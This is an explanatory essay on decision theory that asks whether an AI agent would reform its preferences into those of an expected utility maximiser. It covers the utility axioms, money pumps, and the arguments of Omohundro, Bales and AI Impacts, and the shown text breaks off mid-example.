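# Would an AI agent choose to become an expected utility maximiser?

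## Preferences, lotteries and what it means to maximise expected utility

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. An agent that follows it behaves as though it assigned a number, called a utility, to every possible outcome and chose the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. AI safety researchers have long used the theory to reason about machines that do not yet exist, based roughly on the following argument. An agent whose preferences don't fit any such set of numbers will sometimes give something up for nothing. A capable agent will notice this, so if it can change itself, or if training keeps changing it, it will end up with preferences that do fit.

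Suppose a company has an AI agent that books the venue for its annual conference and can edit its own code. The agent inspects its preferences and finds that it prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam, and Amsterdam to Cardiff. It has no view on whether the company should drop the conference and spend the money on staff training. It gambles on price in one setting and declines what looks like the same gamble in another. It could replace these preferences with a single scoring function, but the edit would take effort. The agent would also have to choose the function and judge the result by its current preferences, since it has no others. Whether the edit is worthwhile depends on what exactly is wrong with those preferences.

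### Outcomes, lotteries and preferences

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) defines an outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. If the booking agent cares only about the city and the price, then "Cardiff, at £40,000" is an outcome. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes, each with its probability. For example, the agent might face a 60 per cent chance of Cardiff and a 40 per cent chance of Amsterdam, because the hall in Cardiff may be full. A sure thing also counts as a lottery, with all of the probability on one outcome.

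For an AI, it is simplest to treat a preference as a disposition to choose. *The Shutdown Problem*, an essay on designing useful agents that don't interfere with their off-switch, says that an agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would reliably choose X over Y in a choice between the two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers instead take a preference to be a judgement that one option is more desirable, which then explains the choice. The first axiom below can look trivial under one of these definitions and doubtful under the other.

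### The four axioms and the theorem

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out four conditions, or axioms, that determine which preferences over lotteries a utility function can describe.

1. Completeness: for every two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. The booking agent ranks Bangkok for certain against a coin-toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam, or finds the two exactly level.
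2. Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C. An agent that puts Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam puts Cardiff above Amsterdam.
3. Continuity: if B stands between A and C in the agent's ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to it as B. Some chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, matches Bangkok for certain.
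4. Independence: a preference between two lotteries survives when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery. An agent that prefers Cardiff to Bangkok also prefers a 30 per cent chance of Cardiff to a 30 per cent chance of Bangkok, where the other 70 per cent is Amsterdam in both cases.

The theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, giving one number to each outcome, such that the agent likes one lottery at least as much as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. The expected utility of a lottery L, which gives outcome Oₖ with probability pₖ, is

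EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ).

A worked case shows where the numbers come from. Suppose the booking agent has broken its circle and now ranks Cardiff first, Bangkok second and Amsterdam last. Give Cardiff a utility of 1 and Amsterdam 0. By continuity there is some chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, that the agent finds exactly as good as Bangkok. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which uses these cities as holiday destinations, supposes that the chance is 3/4, and so Bangkok gets 0.75. Now take a lottery L with a 20 per cent chance of Amsterdam, 50 per cent of Bangkok and 30 per cent of Cardiff:

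EU(L) = 0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.675.

Independence justifies multiplying utilities by probabilities and adding the results, because it allows the agent to swap Bangkok, inside L, for the lottery that matches it. After the swap only Cardiff and Amsterdam remain, and the chance of Cardiff is 0.3 plus three quarters of 0.5, which is 0.675 again. The agent can do the same to every lottery, and then compare any two by which gives the higher chance of Cardiff. This is most of the proof that an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms ranks lotteries by expected utility. The converse is easier to prove. Numbers can always be ranked in order, so an agent that ranks lotteries by expected utility has complete and transitive preferences. A weighted average of a high and a low number can take any value in between, which gives continuity. Mixing the same third lottery into two others in the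 same proportion adds the same amount to the expected utility of each, which gives independence.

The scale is arbitrary. If we multiply every utility by 4 and add 1, Amsterdam has 1, Bangkok 4 and Cardiff 5, and the expected utility of L becomes 3.7. A rival lottery M, with a 60 per cent chance of Cardiff and 40 per cent of Amsterdam, had 0.6 on the old scale and has 3.4 on the new one, so L beats M on both. In general, if u′ = a·u + b with a greater than zero, then EU′(L) = a·EU(L) + b for every lottery, because the probabilities sum to one, and the ranking of lotteries stays the same. Changes that preserve only the order of the cities can alter that ranking. If Bangkok drops to 0.1 on the old scale while Cardiff stays at 1 and Amsterdam at 0, L falls to 0.35 and M stays at 0.6. The agent ranks the cities as before but now chooses M, so its attitude to risk is different.

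This representation theorem shows that an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms exactly when the agent can be described as maximising expected utility. It does not involve trades, losses or the passage of time, and it does not establish that any agent will or should satisfy the axioms. Concluding that advanced AI agents will maximise expected utility therefore requires a further premise, usually one about the losses that agents will suffer if they violate an axiom.

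*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes Gustafsson's book as the most extensive attempt to supply that premise. The book's argument for completeness doesn't rely on the other axioms. Its argument for transitivity assumes completeness, its argument for independence assumes both, and its argument for continuity assumes all three. Gustafsson concedes that the continuity argument is only almost of the same kind as the others. So if the case for completeness fails, the other three arguments lose a premise. Gustafsson is also arguing about what rationality requires. Forecasting what machines will do takes more than that, because a machine may fall short of a requirement or find that the drawbacks of meeting it are too great. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* emphasises the second possibility and cites Adam Bales, who argues that behaving as a maximiser can have considerable drawbacks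 and limited benefits.

### Acting as if one had a utility function, and installing one

In this report, an agent is an expected utility maximiser if it acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some fixed utility function. "Becoming an expected utility maximiser" can also mean writing such a function into one's own code and using it to make choices, which is one way for an agent to meet the behavioural definition.

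*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an introduction to the AI-safety argument for general readers, illustrates how someone can act as if he had a consistent price for a life without having one in mind. A hospital administrator called Robert wants to save as many lives as he can on a fixed budget. He accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every option that costs more than $600,000, and no options in between come up. His behaviour fits any price in that range, so an onlooker could describe him as pricing a life at $510,000 or equally well at $590,000. Robert may have no price in mind. He may think it indecent to have one, and just shuffle the spending until he can find no way to save anyone else.

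The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that one can start from utilities and probabilities and use them to determine what to prefer, or start from preferences and derive the utilities from them. An agent with an installed utility function works the first way. The 1944 theorem works the second way, and it doesn't describe the mechanism behind the agent's choices. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Decision Theory* discusses a related theorem that derives both beliefs and utilities from preferences. It cautions that the resulting functions need not be the agent's actual beliefs and desires, although the best explanation of orderly preferences may well be that they are.

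The distinction weakens the original argument. If an agent would lose something by choosing in ways that no utility function fits, it has a reason to choose differently, but not yet a reason to build a utility function into its code. A rule such as "check that this choice does not waste what the last one gained" might prevent the loss instead.

### Indifference and preferential gaps

The booking agent had no preference between the conference and the staff training. It could be indifferent, ranking the two equally, or it could have no ranking of them at all. Completeness allows only indifference.

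A slight improvement to one option distinguishes indifference from a preferential gap. Suppose an agent has no preference between two identical hotels in Cardiff at the same rate. If taking £1 off the first hotel makes the agent reliably choose it, the agent was indifferent. Now suppose the agent has no preference between the conference and the training course, and still has none when either one becomes £1 cheaper. The agent then has a preferential gap, which is a lack of preference that remains when one of the options gets slightly better. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman, 2023) uses formal terms for this distinction. An agent is indifferent between two options when it likes each at least as much as the other, and finds them incomparable when it likes neither at least as much as the other.

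Gaps in preference can arise between ordinary things. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Robert Aumann (1962) developed a version of the theory that does not assume completeness, and Gustafsson retells one of his examples. Somebody prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea when coffee is likely, and prefers the lottery when coffee is unlikely. The preference need not switch at an exact probability. The drinker may have no preference across a range of probabilities, and a slightly better chance of tea may not create one.

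If preference is defined as reliable choice, an agent that always chooses something can still have incomplete preferences. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports and rejects a common defence of completeness, which is that people, in the end, make choices. On this defence, if preferences are dispositions to choose and the agent must choose something, it either has a preference or is indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that completeness holds automatically if preferences merely represent choice. For a counterexample under the reliable-choice definition, suppose the booking agent picks the conference over the course about half the time, and still does so about half the time when the conference is £1 cheaper, but reliably picks the cheaper conference over the dearer one. No utility function fits all three facts. The first requires the dearer conference and the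 course to have equal utility, the second requires the cheaper conference and the course to have equal utility, and the third requires the two conferences to differ. An observer can therefore find a gap from the agent's behaviour alone, but only by looking at several choices together.

The test is partly stipulated. Gustafsson points out that relabelling every indifference in a perfectly orderly set of preferences as a gap would not make the agent easier to exploit. He therefore counts a gap as indifference if making either option any worse would lead the agent to prefer the other, and reserves the word "gap" for cases that make a practical difference.

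### Dominated strategies, money pumps and foresight

The usual objection to violating an axiom is that the agent may follow a dominated strategy, which is a plan whose result it likes less than the result of another plan open to it. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives an example with fruit. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades her 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, which is 3 apples fewer than if she had made no trades. No exchange rate makes sense of this, because the first trade suggests that an orange is worth at least 4 apples to her and the second suggests that it is worth at most 2. As long as apples are worth something to her, the trades are a mistake however much she values oranges.

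A money pump is a series of offers that leads an agent, by its own preferences, to pay for something it could have kept for free. In the standard example, the agent has circular preferences, like the booking agent's over the three cities. Gustafsson requires that the agent know in advance the whole series of choices it faces, a condition that many informal versions leave out. Without it, the agent might lose money only because somebody else knows more, and there need not be anything wrong with its preferences.

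The condition matters because agents differ in how they use such knowledge. A myopic agent assesses each choice as if it were the only one it would ever make. A foresighted agent predicts what it would do at the last choice and reasons backwards from there to the current one. Suppose Alice foresees that she will sell oranges for few apples at the second and third trades, and suppose that refusing the first trade ends the dealing. If she is foresighted, she sees the first offer as a swap of 8 apples and 1 orange for 5 apples and 1 orange, and she declines. She still has the same odd dispositions about oranges, but here they don't lead to a loss. An argument from losses therefore has to find offers that make foresighted agents lose as well as myopic ones.

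An AI agent could also escape a money pump by modifying itself, either by changing its own preferences or decision rule or by building a successor with different ones. Gustafsson does not count this as an answer to the money pump. He argues that if you have to give up your preferences to stop the losses, the argument against those preferences has succeeded. That is fair when the question is whether the preferences were rational. But an agent deciding whether to edit itself has to weigh the drawbacks of the edit against the losses it expects to face otherwise.

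### Every pair of lotteries

Completeness and independence have to apply to all lotteries over the outcomes in question, because the theorem assumes that every mixture of two lotteries in the set is also in the set. There are infinitely many lotteries over just three cities, and no agent will choose among more than a few of them. The requirement is stranger still in the later theory of the statistician Leonard Savage, which replaces given probabilities with states of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an option that yields a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. Nobody could carry out that option, yet Savage's axioms require the agent to rank it against all the others.

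Von Neumann and Morgenstern knew they were making a strong assumption. They ask the reader to accept "for the moment" the picture of a person whose preferences are "all-embracing and complete", so that the person can compare any two imagined events (quoted in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, 2018). Aumann did not accept complete preferences even as an ideal. In a passage that Lederman quotes at the start, Aumann asks whether rationality demands "definite preference comparisons between all possible lotteries".

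Gustafsson defends the axiom but is willing to narrow its range. One of his principles is that if a slight worsening of one option leaves a gap open, some slight worsening of the other must too. This is difficult to apply to a prospect in which the agent never exists, since it is hard to see how to make such a prospect slightly worse. He replies that one can restrict expected utility theory to prospects whose outcomes could come up in a decision problem the agent might face. How many prospects this excludes depends on whether an agent "might face" a problem involving outcomes that it can describe but is certain it will never see.

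## An agent with circular preferences

No utility function can represent the booking agent's circular preferences. Cardiff would need a higher number than Bangkok, Bangkok a higher number than Amsterdam, and Amsterdam a higher number than Cardiff. Arguments that an AI agent will reform its own preferences usually start with this case, because the agent's loss is easy to see.

### A dollar a trade

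Suppose the agent has $100 and a booking in Cardiff. A broker offers to exchange bookings for $1 each time, and each of the agent's three preferences is strong enough that it would pay the fee.

| Trade | Booking afterwards | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Cardiff | $100 |
| Cardiff for Amsterdam | Amsterdam | $99 |
| Amsterdam for Bangkok | Bangkok | $98 |
| Bangkok for Cardiff | Cardiff | $97 |

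The agent now has the booking it started with and $3 less. It agreed to every trade because it preferred the new city to the old one, and the broker told it nothing false. If the agent keeps judging offers one at a time, the broker can repeat the trades, and after 33 laps the agent has $1 left. A smaller fee only makes this take longer. The loss depends on the assumptions that the agent will pay something to act on its preferences and would rather have more money than less.

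### Omohundro's argument

Steve Omohundro, whose company Self-Aware Systems was working on software that could improve itself, based a forecast about AI on losses of this kind. He made it in two papers, *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro 2007) and *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2008), and explained it in several talks. Economists had usually argued for expected utility theory from axioms. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) points out that it is hard to show that an AI system with a complicated history will obey a particular set of axioms. He thinks it is much more persuasive to show that disobeying them leads to losses.

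1. An intelligent system takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. This holds whether its builders used neural networks, theorem provers or evolutionary algorithms.
2. One thing a capable system can do is change its own software or hardware. A better algorithm helps it at every later moment, so almost any goal gives it a reason to improve itself.
3. Everything the system does uses space, time, matter and free energy, which is energy in a form that can do useful work. A "vulnerability" is anything that uses these up with no benefit by the system's own standards.
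4. Circular preferences are a vulnerability. Somebody who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel. Bets create other vulnerabilities, because a bookmaker can put together a set of wagers that the system accepts and then loses on whatever happens.
5. By the expected utility theorem, a system with no vulnerabilities behaves as an expected utility maximiser.
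6. A system that can inspect and change itself has an incentive to remove each vulnerability it finds, and so it moves towards being an expected utility maximiser.

In a talk that he posted with an early version of *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), he predicts that the system will not only behave like a maximiser but also store its preferences as an explicit utility function. He thinks this would take few more resources than storing them another way, and would make circular preferences impossible. He also assumes that the system's preferences are complete, because it might one day have to choose between any two outcomes.

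The forecast relies on a contrast between self-improvement and evolution. Omohundro describes a bird that mistook its reflection in his car's shiny bumper for a rival, flew at it for hours and came back every day for a month. If its ancestors had lived among shiny bumpers, he says, males that ignored their reflections would have had more offspring than males that attacked them. But evolution makes animals rational only in situations that actually occur. In the talk posted with the paper, Omohundro adds that people, too, behave very rationally in situations that were common in their evolutionary past and can be very irrational in new ones. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, extends the point to markets. Competitors have an incentive to find your weaknesses and take your money, but they put pressure only on the weaknesses they are currently exploiting. A self-improving system, by contrast,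 would consider every possible vulnerability, including those nobody has used yet.

The bird is an odd example because it seems to have had a false belief about the bumper, and an expected utility maximiser with the same belief might have attacked the bumper too. The more serious difficulty is that a system may consider a vulnerability without removing it. Omohundro says that the system will want to remove its irrationalities only if this doesn't take too many resources, and in the earlier talk he says that it must weigh the drawbacks of any change against the chance that the change will do good. Foresight lets the system find more weaknesses than evolution would, but it also lets the system estimate how much each one matters. An agent that expects to meet no brokers has less reason to repair circular preferences than one that meets a broker every day.

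His partial answer is that a system thinking about its long-term future should take seriously some possibilities it now considers very unlikely, because its model of the world may be wrong. This gives remote offers some weight, though perhaps not much. He even suggests that a system whose utility function takes up a lot of storage might make the function less complete by deleting the parts it doesn't expect to use. He thinks this case is probably rare.

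### Yudkowsky's version

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, makes a related argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. He imagines preferring onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Just before he gets a slice of mushroom pizza, he pays a penny to have pineapple instead. He then accepts a free swap to onion and another to mushroom, so he ends up with the slice he started with and has lost a penny. Only one of the three preferences has to be strong enough to pay for. For readers who doubt that anyone cares a penny's worth about pizza, Yudkowsky suggests imagining a stronger preference, such as not having your house burn down. He also suggests thinking of the penny as time spent moving slices around, which nobody gets back, if a reader doesn't see why it is bad for a penny to change hands.

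He concludes that he has followed a dominated strategy, because he could have kept the slice and the penny. The penny is essential here. When all three toppings are free, someone with circular preferences likes each one less than one of the others, so every choice is dominated in the sense that the chooser would prefer another available result, even if no one ever loses anything. Showing a loss requires something outside the circle, such as money or time, that the agent would always rather have more of.

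Unlike Omohundro, Yudkowsky is interested in what an advanced AI would look like to people, and his argument has no step in which the AI edits itself. He accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation in complicated problems. But he argues that if a machine is much more intelligent than we are, any circles left in its preferences will probably be too subtle for us to notice, so it may make sense for us to think of it as coherent. This forecast is weaker than Omohundro's, because a machine could have thousands of circular preferences and still fit it, as long as no human could find them. The forecast may be enough to predict how the machine will deal with people, but it doesn't give the machine a reason to remove the circles.

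### What repair is worth

Suppose the booking agent can put a dollar value on everything at stake. Let n be the number of laps it expects to be drawn into, f the money it loses on each lap, r the cost of making the edit, and s the harm that it expects, by its present preferences, from the way its edited self will choose. The edit is worthwhile when

n × f > r + s.

If the agent expects one lap a year for ten years, at $3 a lap, the edit saves $30. If the computing and checking cost $50, the agent should keep its preferences as they are. If automated brokers are likely to find the agent and run a lap every day for ten years, it would lose about $11,000 without the edit, so the edit is clearly worth making unless s is very large.

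The cost r includes the risk of making a mistake. Omohundro warns that a change which subtly alters a system's goals could make it behave very badly, from its current perspective, for its whole future. He therefore expects systems to study themselves in detail before they change anything. A 1 in 10,000 chance that the edit causes $1 million of damage adds $100 to r.

The philosopher Adam Bales explains where s comes from in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), which considers an AI with circular preferences that could train a successor without them. To break the circle, the successor must lack at least one of the original preferences. Suppose the booking agent prefers Amsterdam to Cardiff, but its successor prefers Cardiff. The successor will pay $1 to move a booking from Amsterdam to Cardiff, which the current agent regards as paying to make things worse. Bales assumes that the current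 agent cares about where the booking ends up and not about which agent makes it. On that assumption, the successor's payments matter to the current agent.

An agent might also fail to make the edit even when it would be worthwhile. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts 2021), an analysis by a research group that studies the future of AI, lists four rough conditions for the edit to happen. The agent must be able to detect the circle, which may be hard if its preferences are not easy to inspect. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough for the agent to prioritise the problem. The prospect of loss must motivate it to become coherent, and it must be able to change its preferences. AI Impacts concludes that agents with preferences face a "coherence pressure", but that this pressure may often be too weak to matter.

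An agent that meets all four conditions still has to decide which of its three preferences to reverse. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* notes that three toppings have six strict orderings, that any of them would prevent the loss, and that the argument gives no reason to choose one over another. Three of the six orderings reverse only one of the booking agent's preferences, so an agent that wants to change as little as possible might choose among those. If all three cities cost the same, one of these orderings leads to Cardiff, one to Bangkok and one to Amsterdam. If the agent ranks the orderings by the city each would choose, it prefers the Cardiff ordering to the Bangkok ordering, the Bangkok ordering to the Amsterdam ordering, and the Amsterdam ordering to the Cardiff ordering. Its preferences among the orderings are therefore also circular, and a broker could charge it $1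 each time it switched to an ordering it preferred.

To break the circle, the agent needs some other basis for choosing. It might find that it would pay $50 to move from Bangkok to Cardiff but only $2 to move from Cardiff to Amsterdam, and drop the weaker preference. It might ask the company, or toss a coin. Or it could put off the edit and settle each preference only when an offer requires it to.

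### Whether the loss gives the agent a reason

In an analysis written mainly by Katja Grace, AI Impacts questions whether the agent would treat the loss as a reason to change. The booking agent thought each of its three trades was an improvement, but together they amount to paying $3 for nothing. According to AI Impacts, the agent could infer that its preferences are faulty, but it could also infer that losing money is good, because the loss is equivalent to a series of exchanges that are each good.

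Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It is willing to trade $2 for an apple and then the apple for $1, and it can repeat this until it has no money. If it regards any two outcomes connected by a series of such trades as equally good, it has to regard all sums of money, and everything money can buy, as equally good. It could then justify making its preferences less orderly just as well as it could justify making them more orderly.

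One reply is that the inference from "each trade was an improvement" to "the whole lap was an improvement" assumes transitivity. It treats a chain of preferences as a preference between the ends of the chain, and an agent with circular preferences doesn't do that. If the booking agent is offered a direct choice between Cardiff with $100 and Cardiff with $97, it reliably takes the $100, so by its own standards the lap left it worse off.

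This answers the claim that the agent has no reason to change, but it doesn't show that the reason is decisive. The agent also prefers Amsterdam with $99 to Cardiff with $100, so it can object to staying put. A myopic agent will go on paying because it never compares the start of a lap with the end. The self-inspecting system that Omohundro describes looks over its whole future, so it would make that comparison and see the loss.

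### Refusing to trade

People who hear about money pumps often reply that they would notice after a round or two and stop dealing with the broker. The usual answer is that there may be other brokers, who could together take the agent's money over many years without any one of them completing a full cycle of trades. An agent can also lose resources without anyone trying to exploit it, as Omohundro's driver does when he wastes fuel going from Palo Alto to San Francisco to Berkeley.

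When the agent stops trading also matters. Suppose the booking agent adopts a rule that it will never go back to a city it has given up. It pays $1 to move from Cardiff to Amsterdam and $1 to move from Amsterdam to Bangkok, and then it refuses to return to Cardiff. The rule limits its loss to $2, but the agent ends up with Bangkok even though it prefers Cardiff, which it had at the start for nothing.

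A foresighted agent does better. Suppose it knows that the broker will make exactly three offers and will leave as soon as it refuses one. It reasons backwards from the last offer. If it held Bangkok, it would pay to move to Cardiff, so accepting the second offer would lead to Cardiff with $97. Refusing the second offer would leave it in Amsterdam with $99, which it prefers, so it would refuse. Accepting the first offer therefore leads to Amsterdam with $99, which the agent prefers to Cardiff with $100. It makes one trade and stops, and it hasn't paid for anything it could have kept for free.

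But a broker who knows the agent's preferences can arrange the offers differently. Suppose the agent has no booking yet.

1. The broker offers Cardiff for a fee of $1. The agent can accept or move on.
2. If it moves on, the broker offers Bangkok with no fee. The agent can accept or move on again.
3. If it moves on again, it chooses between Amsterdam and Cardiff, with no fee for either.

The agent knows all this in advance. At the last stage it would choose Amsterdam, because it prefers Amsterdam to Cardiff. At the second stage it would therefore take Bangkok, because it prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam. So at the first stage it chooses between Cardiff for $1 and Bangkok for nothing, and it pays the dollar. Its foresight leads it to pay, although it could have had Cardiff for nothing by moving on twice. Gustafsson's argument for transitivity uses an arrangement of this kind. An agent that could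 make a plan at the start and keep to it, which philosophers call resolute choice, could still get Cardiff for nothing.

So refusing to trade makes losses less likely but is not a complete defence. A broker can exploit a myopic agent just by repeatedly offering it cities it likes, whereas to exploit a foresighted agent, the broker has to know its preferences, control the order of the offers and let it see the whole sequence. An agent that expects few people to be able to do all this should use a low value of n.

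### Describing the circle away

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has made a more radical objection. According to AI Impacts, he argues that any history of behaviour is consistent with some utility function, because the function might rate that history above all others. For example, a function could assign a utility of 1 to the exact history in which the booking agent goes from Cardiff to Amsterdam to Bangkok to Cardiff and pays $3, and 0 to every other history. The agent would then maximise utility by going round the circle. Shah's own example is an agent that lies on the ground and twitches, which also maximises some utility function.

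In Bales's less artificial version, someone pays a penny to exchange an apple for a banana, another penny to exchange the banana for a carrot, and a third to exchange the carrot for an apple. An observer can describe this person as preferring a banana to an apple at first, then a carrot to a banana, and then an apple to a carrot. These preferences aren't circular, because each holds at a different time. If this kind of description is always available, the forecast that advanced AI will maximise expected utility doesn't rule anything out. An agent would also have no reason to turn itself into an expected utility maximiser, since it would already be one.

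To avoid this result, we have to decide what counts as an outcome before looking at the agent's choices. If an outcome is a city and an amount of money, the booking agent's preferences are circular and its $3 is a real loss. Including the time in outcomes doesn't help if, at a single moment, the agent would choose Cardiff over Bangkok, Bangkok over Amsterdam, and Amsterdam over Cardiff. We could still remove the circularity by counting Amsterdam after giving up Cardiff as a different outcome from Amsterdam after giving up Bangkok. That description might be accurate for an agent that cared about what it had given up, but it would misrepresent the preferences of an agent that cares only about the city and the price.

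The money-pump argument therefore needs some information about what the agent cares about. Bales considers this a serious drawback, because the argument was appealing for how few assumptions it seemed to need to yield predictions about future AI. He suggests that researchers might get the information by studying current AI techniques, if future systems develop from them, or by arguing that successful agents tend to have fairly simple utility functions.

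Grace replies to Shah differently, by considering what agents are likely to turn into. AI Impacts describes a creature that is indifferent to buying a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue balls. If the creature becomes more coherent, it will more likely settle on an exchange rate of about twelve blue balls than start wanting one exact sequence of purchases, or something unrelated like riding a dolphin. Grace expects agents that reform themselves to end up similar to how they started but less conflicted, and so to waste less effort and pursue their goals more forcefully. This seems reasonable for an agent that already wants ordinary things like money, but it is a hypothesis about how agents reform, and the expected utility theorem neither supports nor contradicts it.

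### From exploitable to incompetent

Bales mainly objects to the step from being exploitable in principle to being incompetent. The argument he examines is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that is at least roughly comparable to humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. On this argument, developers will work hard to make such systems competent, keep the more capable ones, and use AI to improve AI. If exploitable preferences make a system less competent, these efforts should remove them. Bales emphasises self-modification less than Omohundro did, because he is unsure whether AI systems will rewrite themselves to avoid exploitation.

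Bales starts with organisations that face strong pressure to decide well. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even if no member's own preferences are circular. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Yet competition has not eliminated majority voting, presumably because few people manage to exploit it or because its benefits outweigh the losses. The comparison is loose because a board is not a single agent, and Bales himself calls these opening considerations "handwavey". He also cites evidence that many animals come closer than humans to satisfying the axioms. More intelligent creatures can respond to more features of the world, so their preferences are more complicated and can conflict in more ways. If the same holds for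 AI, making a system more capable could make it less coherent.

Bales's more careful argument compares the benefits and drawbacks of being immune to money pumps. Hypothetical exploitation does no harm, and actual exploitation is likely only if other agents know about the preferences, want to exploit them and are able to. If an AI has circular preferences about a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral can exploit them. Events might lead an agent round a circle without an exploiter, but Bales thinks this justifies only a limited immunity. Someone who wants an AI's money can also use fraud, threats or better knowledge of the stock market instead, and immunity to money pumps gives no protection against these. He allows that AI may differ from humans here, since an adversary who obtained an AI's source code could learn its preferences in detail.

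On the other hand, the effort spent on tidying preferences could go into something else, such as teaching the system about financial markets. Calculating expected utilities exactly is also computationally intractable if the agent distinguishes enough possible states of the world, so the agent has to approximate or use a coarser description. Bales thinks this drawback is real but not decisive by itself. When he also considers the disagreement between an agent and its reformed successor, he concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity plausibly outweigh its benefits. He doesn't estimate how large any of these drawbacks are, and the answer could be different for an agent that makes millions of trades a day with other software. His argument is strongest against the idea that a competent agent must remove every circle in its preferences.

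An agent that removed all its circular preferences could still violate continuity, which an expected utility maximiser must satisfy. Bales points out that nobody has produced a true money pump for continuity. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent chance of some terrible outcome, and the same penny to avoid a 0.01 per cent chance, or any smaller one. That may look unwise, but the penny buys a lower chance of the terrible outcome, so the agent isn't guaranteed to lose. An agent could therefore be immune to all money pumps and still not be an expected utility maximiser.

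Bales thinks researchers can still use expected utility theory to model advanced AI. They could use a version with fewer axioms, or assume continuity because it makes the model simpler. But in his view they can't treat the theory as the only correct model, or expect it to be informative without some knowledge of the AI's goals. That knowledge may turn out to be more useful than the formalism. He recommends using several models together, including expected utility theory, informal accounts of goal-directed behaviour, and game theory for interactions between AI systems, people and institutions.

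He still thinks that the risk of exploitation will tend to push AGI closer to expected utility maximisation, especially in situations it is likely to encounter, and most of all where exploitation is a serious danger. A booking agent under this pressure would develop a consistent ranking of the cities that brokers regularly offer it, but might keep some circular preferences among cities that never come up.

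## An agent whose attitude to risk violates independence

An agent's preferences can be free of circles and still fit no utility function. The booking agent gambles on price in one setting and declines what looks like the same gamble in another. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices in which many people do something similar. This is easier to follow with sums of money, so suppose the company also lets the agent manage a reserve fund, and the agent cares only about how much the fund gains.

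### The Allais pattern

The agent chooses $1 million for certain over a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. It also chooses a 10 per cent chance of $5 million over an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Each choice seems sensible by itself. Gambling in the first case would put a guaranteed fortune at risk. In the second case the agent will probably get nothing whatever it does, so it may as well try for the larger prize.

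An 11 per cent chance of playing the gamble is a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, because 0.11 × 10/11 = 0.10. So the second choice is the first choice with an 89 per cent chance of nothing mixed into both options, and independence requires the agent's preference to stay the same. No utility function can fit the reversal. If $0 has a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of v and $5 million a utility of 1, the agent prefers the sure million only if v is greater than 10/11. It prefers the 10 per cent chance of $5 million only if 0.10 is greater than 0.11v, so v must be less than 10/11.

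Gustafsson's earlier paper, *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, illustrates the idea behind the axiom with a coin toss that sends you to Freedonia or Sylvania. If the Freedonia trip now comes with travel money and nothing else changes, you should like the whole prospect better. This is hard to deny when the improvement is extra cash, but less obvious when the part that changes is itself a gamble, because how much the agent minds the risk may depend on the rest of the prospect.

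*On The Independence Axiom*, an essay that urges readers to give up expected utility theory, defends the Allais pattern by arguing that a certain million gives the agent a floor, and that only in the first choice would the agent have to give up a floor. In Allais's original version, the first choice is between $1 million for certain and a lottery with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. One reader replied that the agent ought to be bolder in this choice, where people play safe, because both options include an 89 per cent chance of $1 million.

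A machine could produce this pattern with a simple formula, whether or not the pattern is wise. Suppose the agent scores a chance p of winning x, with nothing otherwise, as w(p) × u(x), where w(p) = (p + p²)/2, u($1 million) = 1 and u($5 million) = 1.13. It prefers the sure million, which scores 1, to the gamble, which scores about 0.98. But it prefers the 10 per cent chance of $5 million, which scores about 0.0622, to the 11 per cent chance of $1 million, which scores about 0.0611. The agent assigns a number to every outcome and can rank any two of these options, but it weights those numbers by w(p) rather than by p. Economists call this family of rules rank-dependent utility. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, commenting on the essay, notes that they began as descriptions of how people choose, although Lara Buchak defends one as an account of how people should choose.

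### Paying to switch and paying to switch back

Suppose the agent holds a lottery ticket with an 11 per cent chance of winning $1 million.

1. Before the draw, a broker offers to change the prize from $1 million to the gamble, for $1. This would turn an 11 per cent chance of $1 million into a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, so the agent pays.
2. The draw takes place. If the number doesn't come up, the agent has lost $1.
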